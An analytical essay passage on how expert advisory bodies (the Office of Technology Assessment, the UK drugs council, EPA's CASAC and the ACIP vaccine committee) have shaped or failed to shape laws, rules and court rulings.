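A disaster does not always produce a law, either. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial chemical accidents and, like the NTSB, can only recommend changes, though the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department must respond to its recommendations within 180 days. In November 2006 the board recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue a general standard on combustible dust, fine particles that can explode when they hang in the air. On 7 February 2008 sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, killing 14 workers. The House passed a bill that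 April to require a standard, but the Senate did not. OSHA began work on one in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

Chatsworth happened seven months after the refinery explosion, in the same Congress, and in both cases an investigator had already recommended a specific rule. The rail requirement had the advantage that Congress was close to passing a rail safety law that could include it, and it applied to only a few dozen railways. A dust standard would have covered thousands of workplaces in many industries, so it had more potential opponents. The Chemical Safety Board's position is also less secure. The White House proposed closing the board in 2025, as it had several times during the first Trump administration, when Congress kept funding it.

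## The record of the US Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, usually listed options and left the choice to legislators. Researchers therefore cannot trace what became of each recommendation, as they can with an accident investigator's, and must look for OTA's influence in the laws and budgets that followed its reports. One study clearly reached the senators who drafted a law on lie-detector tests. There is much less evidence for claims that other studies saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

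### How the office worked

Congress wanted its own experts because it distrusted those who worked for the president. In the 1972 debate Charles Mosher, a Republican supporter of the bill, complained that the executive agencies' expertise left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The original bill let the president appoint some members of the office's governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to put members of Congress in charge instead (Kunkle 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*). The House passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided.

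The final law gave the board six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The board appointed the director and approved each study. A committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study. In practice, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

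For a typical study, OTA staff recruited an advisory panel from opposing sides of the issue. The panel for a 1993 study of drug companies' research costs included economists, activists and company officials. The staff then wrote a report that ended with a list of policy options and sent it to outside reviewers. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, put the cost of a project at about half a million dollars and the time at 18 to 24 months. OTA employed between 140 and 200 people, consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year and cost about $20 million a year in the 1990s. Only a few hundred of its roughly 750 documents were book-length assessments.

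The law did not require committees to request an OTA study before legislating or to respond to one afterwards. OTA therefore had a weaker legal link to decisions than the NTSB, because the transport secretary must respond to NTSB recommendations.

### The polygraph study and the 1988 law

A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In February 1983 Brooks, by then chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to assess the scientific evidence for the test. The Reagan administration was moving that year to test many more federal employees who handled secrets.

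OTA published its answer in November. It found ten field studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners in those studies correctly identified 86 per cent of guilty people and wrongly judged 19 per cent of innocent people to be deceptive, though the second figure ranged from 0 to 75 per cent across the studies. OTA found almost no research on using the polygraph to screen job applicants or employees who were not suspected of anything in particular.

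Screening also has a mathematical problem because most people tested are innocent. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with hypothetical groups of 1,000 people.

| Guilty people among 1,000 | Assumed accuracy of the test | Guilty people identified | Innocent people wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | about 47 | about 47 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 50 |
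| 1 | 99% | 1 | 10 |

In February 1988 the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources recommended a bill to restrict lie-detector tests by private employers. Its report, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), quotes OTA's conclusion that little evidence supported screening. It also repeats, without crediting OTA, the figure of 47 innocent people wrongly flagged in every 1,000 tested. The senators or their staff had evidently read the study, but not very carefully. The report leaves out the assumption that 50 of the 1,000 were guilty, and it applies the figure to the method used in criminal investigations, although OTA had used it to illustrate mass screening.

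Some federal restriction on polygraph testing would probably have passed without OTA. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since 1973, and the House had passed bans on most private testing in two successive Congresses, the second by 254 votes to 158. Twelve states already prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. The American Medical Association had told the committee that the polygraph was only somewhat better than chance.

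OTA's evidence did more to shape the terms of the law. The House bill exempted particular industries from its ban, while the Senate bill distinguished between uses of the polygraph, as OTA had. The Senate bill banned pre-employment and random testing, which the committee estimated made up about 85 per cent of tests, but allowed an employer to request a test, under strict conditions, from an employee reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific loss. Congress kept this distinction in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988.

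The timing complicates even this claim. OTA's study had been available since 1983, yet in the previous Congress the bill's main sponsors, Republican Orrin Hatch and Democrat Edward Kennedy, had proposed a total ban on private testing. Their new version won the support of bankers, retailers and railways that opposed the House bill. The sponsors therefore had a political reason to compromise, and OTA had given them a scientific basis for deciding which tests to allow.

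Congress also applied OTA's evidence to people OTA had not studied. Brooks and Horton had asked about federal employees, but the law exempted government employers. The Senate committee's main reason for the exemption was that the Constitution already gave public employees some protection.

### Missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build a shield against Soviet missiles. In April 1984 OTA published the first of three reports on it, a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist on contract who worked without the usual advisory panel. He concluded that the system had only a remote chance of working as advertised, and that the government should not base policy on that chance.

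The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information over a paper on missile defence. John Gibbons, OTA's director, asked three analysts to review the paper. They commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. A second report, in 1985, followed OTA's normal procedures and was more balanced, but it still offered supporters of the proposed system little hope. In 1988 OTA concluded that the system would at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles.

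According to Keiper, the 1988 report gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling back the programme. This suggests that OTA's work contributed to the debate, but does not show that it changed the decision. Opponents could also object to the programme's cost and its effect on arms-control treaties, and Keiper names no member who changed sides because of the report.

The reports had a clearer effect on OTA's own reputation. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator, called its work on missile defence "pernicious" in 1988, and some Republicans still resented it when they took control of Congress in 1995. Kunkle writes that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after the 1984 dispute. Its later reports on missile defence were an exception.

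### The savings claims

In the early 1990s the Social Security Administration planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years on new computers and network equipment. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, had already pointed out several potential problems when OTA was asked for its own judgement. In 1994 OTA concluded that the upgrade was sound, but that the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its service to the public.

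Keiper writes that Congress then worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars, but gives no source or calculation. The claim appeals to OTA's supporters because a saving of $300 million would have paid for the office for about 15 years. To check the claim, a researcher would need to know what the agency requested, what Congress approved and what the agency eventually spent. If Congress only postponed the purchase, most of the saving would disappear. GAO's earlier criticism might also have led to the same cut.

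Supporters have also credited OTA with savings from the closure of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Congress set up the corporation in 1980 to subsidise fuel made from sources such as coal and oil shale, and abolished it in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen by then, which weakened the case for the subsidies regardless of OTA's advice. The corporation's unspent budget counts as a saving from that advice only if Congress would otherwise have spent it.

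Keiper links a few other reports to laws on subjects such as trucking and worker dislocation. He also quotes a former OTA employee who thought inaction by Congress was sometimes a good result. If that is right, a list of laws would understate OTA's influence, because it would omit the bills that OTA helped to stop.

### How congressional staff used the reports

*The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (Whiteman, 1985) distinguishes three ways committees use analysis. In substantive use, it helps them form a position. In elaborative use, it helps them work out the details of a position they already hold in outline. In strategic use, it helps them defend a position they have settled on.

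The polygraph study fits elaborative use best, because its sponsors already wanted restrictions and needed to decide how far to go. Democrats' use of the missile-defence reports looks strategic. Strategic use can still change the outcome if a credible report persuades undecided members, but this effect is harder to detect because the people citing the report would have voted the same way without it.

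Weiss (1989) interviewed committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. They also took seriously its warnings of problems and its guidance on particular issues, but seldom used it to rethink a problem. They valued information more when they knew and trusted its source and understood its political motives. This suggests that a reputation for fairness made OTA's reports more useful, even to people who wanted them for political advantage.

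Five employees of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined 18 reports and interviewed congressional staff for an internal review, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). The staff generally rated the reports well for objectivity but less well for readability and timeliness, and most of the current staff interviewed typically had time to read only the summary. Eight of the 18 reports had no index, which made it hard for someone drafting a bill to find the details behind a finding. OTA also prepared one-page summaries for members of Congress.

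### Neutrality as a strategy for survival

Bimber tested his theory about experts' strategies mainly on OTA. The office could lose one party's support if a study pleased the other, so he argued that neutrality was a strategy for survival as well as a professional ideal.

OTA's early history supports this argument. Several board members placed their own staff in the office during the 1970s. In May 1977 Emilio Daddario, the first director, resigned abruptly amid reports that Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted to install an aide in his place. Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. A week later, however, a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation".

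The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage, although one senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget if he did. Peterson then asked more than 5,000 outsiders for advice and drew up his own list of subjects to study. Hatch objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception, and Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half. His successor, Gibbons, instead kept OTA to questions that Congress had asked and refused to endorse legislation. By 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, reported that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

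This credibility had practical value. Hatch had opposed Peterson's plans and Kennedy had been accused of running the office for himself, yet both sponsored the polygraph bill that drew on OTA's evidence. But OTA's caution also made its achievements hard to see. Bimber wrote that it "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way" but helped committees frame issues. Kunkle warned in 1995 that an office that avoided controversy to protect its reputation risked becoming invisible.

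### The closure

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA was the smallest of the four agencies that supported Congress and accounted for about 1 per cent of the legislative budget. Closing it would save little money but would show that Republicans were willing to abolish an entire agency.

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, acknowledged that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other bodies, such as GAO and the Congressional Research Service, could do the same work. Daniel Inouye, a Democratic senator, replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' requests. The National Academies were another possible substitute, but Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University later argued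 that their committees usually try to agree on a recommendation, while members of Congress often want a trustworthy account of their options.

Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, said many reports arrived after Congress had decided. Julie Gorte, a former OTA employee, replied that the office mostly studied "termites in the basement" rather than the "wolf at the door". The polygraph study supports her, because OTA finished it in nine months and Congress was still using it more than four years later. But OTA's own reviewers had heard the same complaint from congressional staff, so Walker's criticism was more than an excuse to close the office.

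The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. In a 1980 book, the journalist Donald Lambro called OTA's studies shoddy and said they reflected Kennedy's views. Bunk, a history website, notes that a 1977 GAO review had credited the office with significant contributions. Even Heritage praised OTA's general quality controls while attacking its first missile-defence paper. But the choice of subjects could have been partisan even if each report was fair. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, so for all but the last months of OTA's existence they chaired the House committees that could request studies and had more say over the subjects.

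These criticisms do not explain why so few members defended OTA. It worked mainly with committee chairs, and requests came disproportionately from a few committees. Most ordinary members had no direct connection with it, and many of the Republicans elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. Bimber also observed that OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than the other support agencies. No committee needed an OTA report to pass a bill, so Congress could continue legislating without the office.

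Cato Unbound suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing. This seems doubtful, because its most likely supporters were the Democrats, who had just lost control of Congress. A formal role in legislation would probably have protected it better than a partisan one.

Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save OTA by moving it into the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the transfer never became law. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

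### Congress before and after 1995

Comparing laws on technical subjects from before and after OTA closed in 1995 is a poor way to tell whether it improved legislation, because much else changed at the same time. Republicans took control of Congress and cut funding for committee staff, whose numbers fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. There is also no agreed measure of how good a technology law is.

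Advocates of reviving OTA rely on examples. *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar, 2018) describes two 2011 anti-piracy bills whose supporters did not understand how the bills would affect internet security, and a 2016 encryption proposal that security experts considered technically illiterate. These cases are good evidence that Congress lacked expertise, but none of the three proposals became law. Public protest, industry lobbying and White House opposition helped stop the anti-piracy bills without an assessment from an office like OTA, though such an office might have kept Congress from drafting them.

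Congress's later behaviour is better evidence that it missed some of what OTA had done. At first it asked the National Academies for more studies, though the Congressional Research Service reports that requests soon returned to their earlier level. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try a technology assessment. GAO chose to assess the use of fingerprints and other biometric identifiers at the border, consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002.

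GAO's technology assessment programme remained small for many years. It published 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year, while OTA had published 20 to 30 reports a year in its later years. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a new assessment centre at GAO. Congress gave the work a larger and more regular budget of $2.5 million for 2008, and in 2019 GAO created a separate office for it, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140, roughly OTA's authorised size. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) still described it as a little office in OTA's shadow, whose growth would depend on winning legislators' trust.

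Attempts to restore OTA have failed. The closest came in 2019, when the House approved $6 million to reopen it, but the final budget included no money for it. The same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had commissioned to study its need for scientific advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a new adviser's office. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring the office back, which raised doubts about whether it would sustain a revived one.

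There is little legal obstacle to reviving OTA. Congress stopped its funding but did not repeal the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. The political obstacle is the appearance of partisanship, which Gibbons spent 14 years trying to manage. Zach Graves, who favours revival, has worried that most of the support for it comes from Democrats, which could make a new office look partisan before it published anything.

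## Rule-making and court records on drug, air quality and vaccine advice

Congress never had to request reports from the Office of Technology Assessment or respond to them. Three advisory committees have stronger legal ties to the officials they advise. British ministers must consult an expert panel before they change a drug's legal class. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must explain any important departure from the recommendations of its air quality advisers. Most American insurers must cover vaccines that the government's vaccine advisers recommend and the CDC adopts. The committees' records suggest that advice has more effect when the legal tie is stronger, but that officials then also have more reason to choose who provides it.

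### Drug classes in Britain

Parliament created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The Act divides illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for A. Possession carries up to five years in prison for a Class B drug and up to two for a Class C drug. Ministers must consult the council before they move a drug between classes or add a new one, but the Act does not require them to follow its advice or explain a refusal. A court could overturn a change made without consultation, but it would have much less to review if a minister consulted the council and then rejected its advice.

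| Year of advice | Drug | Council's advice | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cannabis | Move from B to C | Accepted |
| 2005 | Cannabis | Keep in C | Accepted |
| 2008 | Cannabis | Keep in C | Rejected; moved to B |
| 2009 | Ecstasy | Move from A to B | Rejected; kept in A |
| 2010 | Mephedrone | Add to B | Accepted |
| 2013 | Khat | Do not control | Rejected; added to C |
| 2020 | GHB | Move from C to B | Accepted |
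| 2023 | Nitrous oxide | Do not control | Rejected; added to C |

Ministers followed the council's advice in four of these eight cases. The list covers only well-known decisions on classification, so this is not an acceptance rate for all the council's work. Ministers usually accept its routine advice on newly synthesised drugs.

Ministers accepted both recommendations to treat a drug more strictly, but only two of the six that favoured leniency, and they accepted no lenient recommendation made after 2005. They have sometimes accepted lenient advice on other questions. In 2016, for example, the council advised that a new law on psychoactive substances did not cover alkyl nitrites, the party drugs known as poppers, and the government agreed.

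Even the cases in which ministers accepted the council's advice are weak evidence of influence. David Blunkett, then home secretary, told MPs in October 2001 that he was inclined to move cannabis to Class C, five months before the council recommended it. In 2010 ministers already wanted to ban mephedrone, a stimulant then sold legally, and one council member, Eric Carlin, resigned because he thought political and media pressure had shaped the advice. The 2005 cannabis review is the most likely case of influence. Charles Clarke, Blunkett's successor, had publicly doubted the move to Class C but kept cannabis there after the council advised him to.

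### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council in 2009. That January he published an article estimating that horse riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, told him to apologise. In a lecture that July he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, and criticised the decision to return cannabis to Class B. After the lecture appeared in print in October, Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign. Johnson said Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

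The dismissal did not change any drug's class, because ministers had already overruled the council on cannabis and ecstasy. Johnson objected to the chairman continuing to argue in public, where his position lent weight to the criticism. Five other members resigned within two weeks. In March 2010 the government published principles for dealing with scientific advisers, under which ministers should explain decisions that go against their advice. Courts could not enforce this promise as they could a duty in the 1971 Act.

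Ministers did give reasons when they overruled the council on nitrous oxide (laughing gas). In March 2023 the council advised against controlling it under the 1971 Act, because the penalties would be disproportionate to the harm and the change could burden legitimate users. Selling it for its psychoactive effect was already illegal. Three weeks later the government announced a ban as part of a plan against antisocial behaviour, although the council had found no substantive evidence linking the gas to such behaviour apart from littering. Possession became an offence that November. The law did not require the council's report to support the ministers' reason.

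### How the air quality committee's advice enters the law

EPA sets national limits on six common air pollutants. States must then reduce pollution in areas that exceed the limits. Primary limits protect health, and secondary limits protect public welfare, which includes crops and visibility.

Before the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), EPA had an air quality advisory committee with no basis in statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, a former CASAC chair recalled that EPA "did not necessarily feel obliged to follow" the earlier committee's advice, and the agency abolished it in the 1970s over its members' objections. In 1977 Congress required EPA to appoint an independent committee, which became CASAC. It has seven members, and larger specialist panels have usually helped it with particular pollutants. It reviews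 EPA's summary of the science and recommends new or revised limits.

EPA's duty to give reasons is unusually demanding because the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the agency may not consider costs when it sets air quality limits. The railway regulator could refuse the NTSB's request for automatic braking because it was too expensive, but EPA can reject its air quality advisers' recommendations only for reasons based on health or the strength of the evidence.

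### Recommendations, limits and rulings

The table gives the primary annual limit for fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre and the primary eight-hour limit for ozone in parts per million (ppm). Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can reach deep into the lungs.

| Decision | CASAC's recommended range | Limit EPA set | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13–14 | 15 (unchanged) | Sent back to EPA in 2009 |
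| Fine particles, 2012 | 11–13 | 12 | Upheld in 2014 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | No consensus: some members for 12, others for less | 12 (unchanged) | No ruling; the case has been on hold since 2021 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | 8–10 (majority), 10–11 (minority) | 9 | Upheld in 2026 |
| Ozone, 2008 | 0.060–0.070 | 0.075 | Upheld in 2013 |
| Ozone, 2015 | 0.060–0.070, preferably below 0.070 | 0.070 | Upheld in 2019 |

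All three limits within a range that the committee had agreed on, or that most of its members supported, survived in court. Of the two outside such a range, one failed and the other, the 2008 ozone limit, survived. In Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer calls consistency with CASAC's recommendations both necessary and sufficient for surviving judicial review, but the ozone case shows that it is not strictly necessary.

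These limits do not prove that the committee influenced EPA, because politics could also explain the pattern. Both departures in the table came under President George W. Bush, and the three matches came under Presidents Obama and Biden, whose officials probably wanted stricter limits anyway. But politics alone does not explain Obama's record on ozone. In September 2011 he asked EPA to withdraw a draft rule that would have set the limit at 0.070 ppm, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. EPA could not lawfully have used that reason to justify a weaker limit, but the president could use it to postpone a decision. When a scheduled review required a decision in 2015, EPA chose 0.070 ppm, the loosest value in the committee's range. An agency that wanted the weakest limit it could safely defend in court would have chosen the same number.

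### The 2009 ruling on fine particles

In 2006 EPA's staff and its scientific advisory committee, CASAC, both recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14 micrograms, but the agency kept the limit at 15. CASAC had traditionally left the final choice to EPA once the committee was satisfied with the scientific documents. This time it wrote to the administrator after the proposal and again after the final decision. In the second letter, its members unanimously stated that the decision did not provide the adequate margin of safety that the law requires.

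That December EPA changed its procedure so that political appointees would help choose the studies for review, and CASAC would comment on the staff's policy paper during the public comment period instead of approving it beforehand. Officials said this would speed up reviews, which had always run late. According to the Congressional Research Service, environmental groups and some scientists thought the change would reduce the committee's role. EPA restored much of that role in 2009, under a new administrator.

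States, environmental groups and health groups challenged the annual limit of 15 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears all challenges to national air quality limits. EPA argued that a stricter 24-hour limit would deal with short periods of heavy pollution. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the judges found that EPA had not adequately explained why the 24-hour limit would be enough, how an annual limit of 15 protected vulnerable people such as children, or why it rejected CASAC's advice. Legal Planet's *The Importance of Outside Advisors and Career Staff* (2009) notes that the court repeatedly stressed that the committee and EPA's own staff agreed.

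The court sent the annual limit back for reconsideration, but the limit stayed at 15 until EPA finished a new review and adopted 12 in December 2012. The committee's advice contributed to a ruling against the limit, but the public waited more than six years for a stricter one. The ruling's effect on the final limit is also uncertain, because the Obama administration had taken office a month before the judgment, the law required a new review every five years, and newer studies supported a limit below 13 to 14. The ruling probably did more to deter later administrators from departing from the committee's advice without a detailed explanation.

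### Scientific findings and policy judgements

In 2007 CASAC wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported an ozone limit no higher than 0.070 ppm. EPA set the limit at 0.075 ppm in March 2008, saying the evidence of harm at lower levels was too uncertain. Mississippi and industry groups sued because they thought the limit was too strict, and other states and environmental groups sued because they thought it was too weak.

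In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the primary ozone limit. Its reasoning depended on what kind of advice CASAC had given. If CASAC had reached a scientific conclusion that ozone at 0.070 ppm was likely to harm people, EPA's failure to justify its doubts would have been "unacceptable", according to JD Supra's *Mississippi v. EPA*. But the judges could not tell whether CASAC had done so or had made a more qualitative judgement that its range would protect people with an adequate margin of safety. Congress left the second kind of judgement to the administrator.

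Scientific findings are difficult to separate from policy judgments in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* explains that scientists have found no clear threshold below which these pollutants are harmless. The evidence can show how risk changes with concentration and how uncertain the estimates become at low levels, but not how much remaining risk is acceptable. A committee that recommends a single range has usually combined a finding about harm with a view about how cautious to be.

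The law scholar Richard Lazarus wrote that EPA had won "only by the thinnest of margins". Lazarus (2013) called the duty to explain one of environmental law's signature innovations, because it puts a rival source of expertise into the official record. Judges normally defer to an agency on technical questions but find this harder when a committee the agency must consult has reached the opposite conclusion.

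The court sent the secondary ozone limit back to EPA because the agency had made it identical to the primary limit without determining what level would protect public welfare. In *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels*, Oren concluded more generally that an agency may disagree with its advisers but must give a rational explanation.

The ruling gave CASAC a reason to separate its findings from its preferences, as *The Bush Ozone Standards and the D.C. Circuit* pointed out soon afterwards. The committee did so in its 2014 letter on ozone, advising that the scientific evidence supported a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. It added, as policy advice, that EPA should set the limit below 0.070 because 0.070 offered little margin of safety. EPA chose 0.070, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the choice in *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019). By labelling its preference as policy advice, the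 committee made its position clearer but also easier for EPA to reject.

European courts have set a similar requirement. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the company challenged the EU Council's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health. The Court of First Instance held that an EU institution may depart from such an opinion if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Pfizer still lost, because the Council had relied on parts of the committee's own report and on other expert bodies' work, and the court accepted that the Council could act as a precaution before the science was certain.

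### New members and a different answer

Because judges give weight to CASAC's advice, an administrator who disagrees with it can gain by changing the committee. In October 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, which excluded many academics and left industry scientists eligible. Federal courts rejected the rule in 2020. In October 2018 EPA disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists that was helping CASAC review fine particles. The remaining committee told EPA that it needed such expertise and asked it to restore the panel or appoint a similar one.

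The committee then split over whether to keep the annual limit at 12. Members who wanted to keep it thought the link between fine particles and death or serious illness was still too uncertain. The others pointed to recent studies that found harm in places already below the limit. In December 2020 EPA kept the limit at 12, as the first group had wanted. Members of the disbanded panel had met on their own and recommended a limit of 8 to 10.

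In 2021 the new EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee and appointed a new one. Two of the previous members returned, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new committee unanimously found the annual fine-particle standard of 12 micrograms per cubic meter inadequate, and a majority recommended 8 to 10.

The disbanded panel had recommended the same range in 2019, before the newest studies. This suggests that much of the change in advice between 2020 and 2022 came from the change in members. The two groups were not independent, however, because Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician who had belonged to the disbanded panel, chaired the new committee.

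There is some evidence on the other side. In the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the judges noted that one of the two returning members had earlier supported 12 but now found it inadequate in light of newer evidence. The new studies may have persuaded him. He may also have been responding to new colleagues or to the officials who had just reappointed him, and one member's change of view cannot settle the question.

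The two administrators also used similar evidence differently. In 2020 EPA gave weight to the average of the mean concentrations in the main American studies, which was 13.5, and concluded that the existing limit of 12 was already below it. In 2024 it used the lowest mean concentration in any key study, which was 9.3, and set the limit slightly below that. The second method was stricter, and the D.C. Circuit had approved it in earlier cases. Choosing between the methods was largely a judgement about how cautious to be.

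### A limit that outlasted its agency's support

Industry groups were challenging the 2024 limit of 9 in the D.C. Circuit when the second Trump administration took office. On 28 January 2025, EPA told the members of CASAC and of its general Science Advisory Board that it was "resetting" both groups, according to Michigan Public (2025). The agency first told the court that it would write a replacement rule, but in November it sided with the industry groups and asked the judges to strike the limit down.

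To replace the rule, EPA would have had to propose a new limit publicly and defend it against the advice of a committee that had unanimously found 12 inadequate. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as a way to avoid that process. EPA had no committee to consult in November because it did not fill the vacant seats until March 2026.

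On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously refused the request and upheld the limit. CASAC's advice helped the limit survive a change of administration in two ways. The judges listed the committee's unanimous finding among the reasons that justified the change from 12. They also rejected the argument that President Biden's climate and environmental justice policies had driven the decision, noting that EPA had adopted the committee's recommendation and that nobody had accused the committee of improper motives. The advice did not compel EPA to choose 9, and the court said other limits would also have been permissible.

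A federal district court in California ordered EPA in July to identify the areas that exceed the limit. The deadline is 6 February 2027, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, in which 25 states ask the Supreme Court to overturn the June ruling. Once EPA has identified the areas, their states must write plans to clean them up. The limit is still 9 in late 2026, but states do not yet have to act on it. The ozone limit is still 0.070 ppm, which EPA chose in 2015.

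The June ruling also lets EPA revise a limit ahead of the five-year schedule without a full scientific review. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current administration can use the same process to weaken the limits more quickly. EPA would still have to base a weaker limit on health evidence and explain any departure from CASAC's advice, so the new members' views matter a great deal.

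*Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of those members is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats and many were candidates. Tony Cox, who led the committee when it split over the limit of 12, is chairman again. The law reserves one seat for a physician, and specialists in conditions linked to air pollution have held it for 50 years. Joselow (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that EPA gave the seat to an ophthalmologist and political commentator. The agency says the new committee will provide "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice. The committee held its first public meeting in July 2026.

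EPA asked the court to restore the limit of 12 before any of these people had joined the committee. If they now recommend a weaker limit and EPA adopts it, that will be poor evidence that they influenced EPA. It would fit the strategic-selection account, in which officials choose advisers who support what they already want.

### Vaccine advice and who pays for vaccines

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends to the CDC which vaccines Americans should receive, and at what age. Besides the insurance rule, a 1993 law created Vaccines for Children, a programme that buys the vaccines on a list ACIP establishes and supplies them free to about half of American children. State laws often referred to ACIP's recommendations too, for example to set which vaccines pharmacists could give.

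In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and appointed replacements. He said the old committee had conflicts of interest and had lost the public's trust. Some of the main changes in vaccine policy before and after the removals did not come from the committee.

| Date | Change | Did ACIP vote first? |
|---|---|---|
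| May 2025 | Kennedy ends the recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | No |
| September 2025 | COVID-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision at all ages | Yes, with new members |
| December 2025 | The first hepatitis B dose at birth becomes an individual decision for most newborns | Yes, with new members |
| January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children | No |

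Kennedy had acted on COVID-19 vaccines before he replaced the committee, and the new members then moved policy in the same direction. Their advice seems to have given officials a justification more than it persuaded them. Officials apparently did not always think they needed one, since the CDC made the January change without a vote by the committee Kennedy had chosen.

But the new members were not entirely predictable. In September they tied on a proposal that states should require prescriptions for COVID-19 vaccines, and the chairman broke the tie by voting against it. They also postponed the hepatitis B vote, and three of the 11 members who voted in December opposed the change. Susan Monarez, whom the administration had dismissed as CDC director in August, told senators that Kennedy had wanted her to approve the committee's recommendations in advance. He denied it. If her account is right,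 he saw both the committee's votes and the director, whose approval its recommendations needed, as possible obstacles.

The changes also had less financial effect than the committee's legal role would have allowed. Insurers must still cover a vaccine that the CDC recommends as an individual decision, and federal officials said the free supply of vaccines would continue. The votes mainly changed the government's advice to doctors and parents.

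### Judges, states and insurers respond

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy ruled in their favour. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had instead picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the votes taken under Kennedy and blocked the January cut in the childhood schedule, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.

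The administration appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, some appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained why this remedy was lawful. The government argued that the order had left ACIP without enough members to issue recommendations, including those for flu vaccines. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling.

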